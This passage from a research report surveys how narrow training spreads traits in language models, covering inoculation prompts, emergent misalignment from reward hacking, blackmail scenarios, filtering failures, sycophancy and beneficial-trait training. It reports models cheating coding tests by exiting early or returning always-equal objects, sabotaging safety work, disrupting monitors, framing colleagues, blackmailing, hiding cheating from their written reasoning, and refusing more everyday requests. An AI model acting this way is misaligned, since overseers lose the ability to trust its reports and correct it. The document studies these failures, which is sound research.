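| GPT-4.1, obvious lies about trivia | 21.6% | 11.6% |
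| GPT-4.1, insecure code for a class | 8.0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for a class | 11.6% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, obvious lies about trivia | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B, obvious lies about trivia | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Qwen3-32B hardly benefited, but even a model's own answers can be unusual for it, and the researchers had kept only answers that passed an arbitrary filter, such as avoiding words that began with a certain letter. In another test, they sorted answers from five models by how probable they were under the original Qwen3-32B. Training on the most probable answers led to a misalignment rate of 2.7% under the inoculation prompt, compared with 15.8% for much less probable ones. The important factor may be how probable the answers are for the model being trained, regardless of which model wrote them.

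Including written reasoning in the training answers gave less consistent results. After DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on another model's answers with the reasoning included, its rate was 3.1%, compared with 18.4% in the table. But the rate was still only 6.3% when the reasoning was deleted from those same answers, so most of the improvement came from something else about the data. Reasoning didn't help Qwen3-32B at all, and its rate was 17.0%.

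Gautam and colleagues repaired inoculated models after training. They asked each model 200 questions without the inoculation prompt, dropped the misaligned answers, and kept about 126. They then trained the model to give those same answers when the inoculation prompt preceded the questions. Before the repair, three models trained on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the prompt was restored. Afterwards, the rate was near zero. Training on 200 general instructions only partly lowered the rate, so extra training alone doesn't explain the result.

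The repair also worked on prompts it had not included. Paraphrases and indirect prompts produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time after sports training and at most 4% after medical training. Prompts that directly asked for a malicious, evil assistant still produced some misaligned answers. The method needs no new human feedback and very little computing, but it requires the model's ordinary answers to be good. It could also weaken what the model learned from the narrow training if the model shows that learning only under the inoculation prompt.

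### Tests to add

A conditional trait is sometimes desirable. The medical company would want its assistant to be extra cautious about medical questions but not about recipes. The difficult cases would be those where a user mentions a health problem while asking about something else. A developer can look for such cases by repeating the general tests with different cues.

| What to change in the test questions | Example for the medical company |
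|---|---|
| Subject | A bread recipe for a user who mentions having asthma |
| Format | A Python question laid out like the graded medical questions |
| Training prompt | The exact prompt, paraphrases of it and its opposite |
| Other system prompts | The company's own product instructions, with dates and customer details |

The original model should answer the same questions under the same prompts. Otherwise the developer could mistake obedience to a prompt for a hidden trait, as the 36.8% and 39.7% above show. A copy trained on harmless answers is a useful second comparison.

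The developer should test a model trained on the full mixture, since the bad examples alone may look harmless, and should repeat the training if possible. The developer should also report results for each question as well as the average. Rare failures take many answers to find. If 0.41% of answers are misaligned, a test of 100 answers has about a one-in-three chance of catching at least one, and a 95% chance requires about 730 answers.

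These tests require knowing the training data. Someone who has downloaded a model whose training data is secret can only guess at the cues, and is better off starting with the formats, subjects and system prompts that the model will be used with.

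## What happens when deployed models are trained?

Most of the experiments so far trained a small model once, on a few thousand examples. Large developers train a model in many stages and often reuse its answers as data for later models. This gives a trait more chances to spread and makes its source harder to find.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the reward for playful answers used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality tended to be higher when an answer mentioned goblins or gremlins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of all responses but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as other answers had.

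The other third of the mentions came from answers without the Nerdy personality. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but mentions without that prompt rose by nearly the same proportion during training. Some of the model's answers then became fine-tuning data, which probably reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

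OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so its coding assistant needed an explicit instruction about goblins. The medical company's warnings about bread could spread in the same way but would be harder to trace, because a keyword search can't find needless caution.

### Cheating on coding tests

Reward hacking can have more serious effects. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with reinforcement learning on coding tasks from the company's own training. The model could pass the tests without solving the task, for example by ending the program with a success code before the tests ran, or by returning an object that counts as equal to any other.

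In a result that Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues summarise in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, a model reliably learned to cheat. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety work. An inoculation prompt reduced this wider misalignment.

The set-up was partly artificial because Anthropic told the model about the cheats, either in the prompt or by training it on invented documents that described them. This is a plausible shortcut, since real documents about reward hacking could easily end up in pre-training data, but the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover the cheats unaided.

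Outsiders can't rerun the experiment on Claude, but Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, they trained four models on about 70,000 invented documents, then on ordinary instructions, then on programming problems with the same loopholes. The two Olmo models learned to cheat, while the two GPT-OSS models did not. The table shows how often the Olmo models gave misaligned answers on four tests.

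| Model | Run | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor | Alignment questions | Open questions from the insecure-code study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 1 | 65.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Olmo 7B | 2 | 39.0% | 10.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Olmo 32B | 1 | 25.0% | 9.0% | 1.5% | 2.1% |
| Olmo 32B | 2 | 15.0% | 15.0% | 1.5% | 2.7% |

Much of the misalignment appeared in the test about framing a colleague, so a developer who used only the open questions would have seen very little of it. Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same problems with the loopholes closed. Olmo 32B was significantly more misaligned than its control, but the result for Olmo 7B was less clear because its control had also become slightly misaligned.

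Training on the invented documents made two of the four models more misaligned before any reinforcement learning. Anthropic had not seen this in its own model. Some of the open models' misalignment may therefore come from learning about cheating rather than from being rewarded for it.

The inoculation result is also uncertain. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B under six versions of the system prompt, some of which allowed or requested cheating. The model learned to cheat under all six, and it was most misaligned on the framing and monitoring tests when trained with inoculation prompts. The study doesn't refute Anthropic's finding, because it tested only one model and used a KL penalty that may itself have reduced misalignment. But outsiders have yet to clearly reproduce the benefit in this setting.

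With a stronger KL penalty, the models still cheated, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. They were also less misaligned on the other tests. A developer might take both changes as signs of success, although the cheating had only become harder to see. Golechha and colleagues compared only a few runs and don't claim that the penalty caused these changes.

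Golechha and colleagues suggest several reasons why their models became less consistently misaligned than Anthropic's. The models may have been too small, or may have memorised the three cheats without learning to look for loopholes in general. Open models may also have a weaker sense of themselves as an assistant, which would make them less likely to go from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". The two sets of misalignment rates aren't directly comparable, because Golechha and colleagues replaced the judges with a stricter one that no longer counted confused or evasive answers as misaligned.

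### Why filtering often fails

The obvious way to correct a bad trait is to remove the training examples that show it. For Google's Gemini models, it makes sense to look for these examples in the fine-tuning data, because later training seems to have changed their safety little. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had only pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. The two kinds scored very similarly on safety tests. The researchers warn against assuming the same of other model families.

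But filtering this data worked surprisingly badly. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* investigates three traits:

- Negative emotion: the researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong, using a test adapted from *Gemma Needs Help* (2026), and a judge rated the emotion in its answers from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion: the model summarised documents dated 2026, and a judge checked whether it doubted that the year was really 2026.
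- Blackmail: the model faced a contrived scenario in which it had an opportunity to blackmail someone.

To find the source of these traits, the researchers took 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's public training data and collected several sets of answers to them. One set was the original Olmo data, written by two other models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese models Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set. The researchers then trained a pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash on each set. A model that writes training answers for another is called its teacher.

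Gemini 3 Flash showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro. These traits largely disappeared when it was trained on the original Olmo answers to the same prompts, so the answers must have caused most of the difference. Negative emotion, however, was lower with the Olmo prompts whichever teacher wrote the answers.

The researchers then replaced Gemini's answers with Olmo's on only the 734 prompts where either model's answer mentioned a date. Date confusion disappeared, but it remained almost unchanged when they dropped those prompts instead. Blackmail followed the same pattern when they did this with the 540 prompts where either answer involved role-play.

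Epifano's medical experiment also favoured replacing bad answers over deleting them. The toy model with two features suggests why. Suppose ten date prompts show the trait at strength 1, and ten other prompts show a trace of it, at 0.2, which is too faint for a filter to catch. Training then minimises

10(b + d − 1)² + 10(b − 0.2)² + b² + d²,

where d now applies only to date prompts. Dropping the date prompts removes the first term. Replacing their answers changes the 1 in that term to 0.

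| Change to the data | Trait on date prompts | Trait on other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.931 | 0.244 |
| Drop the date prompts | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Replace their answers | 0.015 | 0.168 |

Dropping the date examples leaves nothing in the data to show how to answer a date prompt, so the faint trace in the other answers carries over to date prompts. Replacing the dropped examples with good answers to date prompts cancels the trace on those prompts. Dropping had far less effect in Gemini than in the toy model, so faint traces can explain why replacement works better, but perhaps not why dropping failed so completely.

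Google DeepMind considered seven explanations, which fall into five groups:

| Why might the trait survive filtering? | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples | Still possible |
| The answers carry hidden traces of their teacher | Unlikely here, because the teacher and student had different starting weights |
| The remaining answers fit a character who would also have the trait | Still possible, but the three traits behaved too differently for one simple "Gemini" character |
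| The prompts encourage the trait, or leave the right behaviour unclear | Unlikely for date confusion and blackmail, plausible for negative emotion |
| Pre-training fixes the trait, whatever the later data | Doesn't fit date confusion or blackmail, which changed with the teacher |

The second explanation refers to subliminal learning. In one example, number lists written by a model that preferred owls made another model prefer them too. Anthropic found that this doesn't happen when the two models have different base models, but it remains a risk when a developer trains a model on answers from an earlier version of that model. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) reports that unsafe behaviour passed from a teacher model to its student after the data was filtered, even in larger models where the filter had kept most of the data. On-policy answers helped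 in several earlier experiments, but they may be a poor choice if the model that writes them already has the unwanted trait.

Blackmail increased even when Google DeepMind used Gemini's answers for only 89 of the 10,000 prompts. All 89 came from WildGuardMix, and either Gemini or the Olmo teachers had refused each one. Kaczér and colleagues took their interleaved data from WildGuardMix too, so when a developer interleaves safe-looking answers, it matters which model wrote them.

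These are preliminary results from an informal research update. The blackmail comparison is also harder to interpret than the one for dates, because the finished Olmo model almost never noticed the opportunity for blackmail. Gemini 3 Flash trained on Olmo's data noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other versions, but even when it noticed, it was the least likely to resort to blackmail, so lower ability doesn't explain the whole difference.

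### A filter with nothing to find

Outsiders can examine a similar failure in Olmo 3, because its training data is public. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked models factual questions, then told them their correct answers were wrong. The 7-billion-weight Olmo model gave in 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% of the time after direct preference optimisation.

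The preference data contained no obvious examples of this behaviour. Only 11 of about 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the preferred and rejected answers both did as the user asked. A filter that had worked on other traits removed up to 60,000 examples with little effect.

The cause seems to be the choice of models that wrote the training answers. In about half of the data, Qwen3-32B wrote every preferred answer and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote every rejected one. The larger model gave in to users 22.5 times as often. Training on these pairs may have taught the Olmo model to give in more often as well as to write better answers.

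To test this, Blank and colleagues trained 15 models with different pairs of teachers. If s_C is how often the teacher of the preferred answers gives in, and s_R is the same rate for the teacher of the rejected ones, then

ln(s_C / s_R)

explained 76% of the variation in how often the trained models gave in. Swapping the labels on the original data gave the most striking result. With Qwen3-32B's answers preferred, the trained model gave in 35% of the time. With Qwen3-0.6B's answers preferred, it did so 0.6% of the time.

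Swapping the labels isn't a practical correction because it also trains the model to prefer worse answers. But a developer can test possible teachers for unwanted traits before using them to generate data, which takes much less work than searching the data afterwards. Using many teachers may also help. The other main part of Olmo's preference data drew on 23 models, and training on it alone caused less than half of the increase.

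### Can narrow data spread good behaviour?

If training on bad medical advice can make a model worse on other subjects, training on good medical advice might make it better. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in June 2026. They chose 15 beneficial traits, such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and had a language model write realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields. Each conversation came with criteria for a good answer, and they used reinforcement learning to reward the model being trained for meeting them.

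These conversations made up 5% of the training data, and the other 95% was OpenAI's standard mixture. A baseline model used only the standard mixture, with the same amount of compute. On 53 tests built separately from the training data, the model trained with the conversations did better than the baseline on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse than the baseline on three.

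In a second experiment, the 5% covered only health. The resulting model beat the baseline on 17 of 19 tests, 14 of them significantly, and was significantly worse on one. The table shows four tests on other subjects, scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Test | Baseline | Health data only |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6 | 40.0 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5 | 66.3 |
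| Alignment questions | 94.0 | 98.3 |
| General misalignment | 84.0 | 87.7 |

The last difference could easily be chance, but the first is large, and medical knowledge can't explain it. In a summary on OpenAI's alignment blog, Jagadeesh and colleagues call the result "initially surprising". Transfer also worked in the other direction, since the model still improved on health tests when they left out all health and science conversations.

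The reward mattered more than the conversations. A control model trained on the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness did not improve significantly on any of ten tests, while the model trained with the beneficial reward improved significantly on seven. A company that already has narrow data could therefore get quite different effects on a model's wider behaviour, depending on what it rewards.

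More frequent refusals don't explain most of the new model's gain on the alignment tests. It refused 23.9% of requests in those tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, but when Jagadeesh and colleagues counted only questions that both models had answered, it was still better on 19 of 20 tests. The training was meant to improve the model's judgement, but it also raised refusals in everyday chat from 1.5% to 2.7%, which is the kind of spillover the medical company is worried about.

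The model might also have learned to recognise tests and behave better in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests drew on data from real use, and the model did better on 14 of these. The average gain on these tests was only 3.6 points, which is probably a better guide to the benefit for users than the overall gain of 9.1 points.

How far the good behaviour spread is also debatable, since a test for deception in code and a medical conversation that rewards truthfulness both involve honesty. The health data covered a narrow subject but rewarded a broad range of traits, so the experiment doesn't show that training a single good habit, such as asking about kidney disease, would improve a model generally. The error bars measure variation between test answers, not how much the results would change if OpenAI repeated the training.

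The training might also protect a model against later harm. After further training on bad medical advice, the beneficial model's score on general misalignment fell by 8 points, while another model's fell by 36. But the other model had received no reinforcement learning, so the standard data, which made up 95% of the total, might have provided much of the protection.

While training Claude 4, Anthropic found that the model could take harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, and decided to improve its safety training. According to a summary by Jagadeesh and colleagues, Anthropic later found that training on documents explaining the reasons for good behaviour improved results on new tests more than demonstrations alone did. Some of the benefit remained after later reinforcement learning.

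### What outsiders can't check

All three companies saw narrow parts of training affect unrelated behaviour, but at different stages. The misalignment Anthropic saw and the improvements OpenAI saw came from reinforcement learning, while Gemini's safety traits came mostly from pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. In Olmo, preference training more than doubled how often the model gave in to users. Since the responsible stage varies, a developer should repeat the general tests after each one.

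Outsiders can verify only parts of this work. They can train on Olmo's public prompts, but they can't train the pre-trained Gemini 3 Flash or inspect Google's own fine-tuning mixture. OpenAI used many public tests, but the standard data, some tests and the experimental models are private. When Golechha and colleagues got weaker results than Anthropic, they couldn't tell whether the model, the data or the training method caused the difference.

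Even with access to a model, its developer can't always identify the cause of its behaviour. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reports that it couldn't identify a single root cause, and that its checks before release had not warned it of such serious misalignment. Biased reasoning had become less common in its newer production models, and Anthropic hypothesises that changes to the training environments were responsible. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a hacking exercise that can't be solved within the permitted scope.
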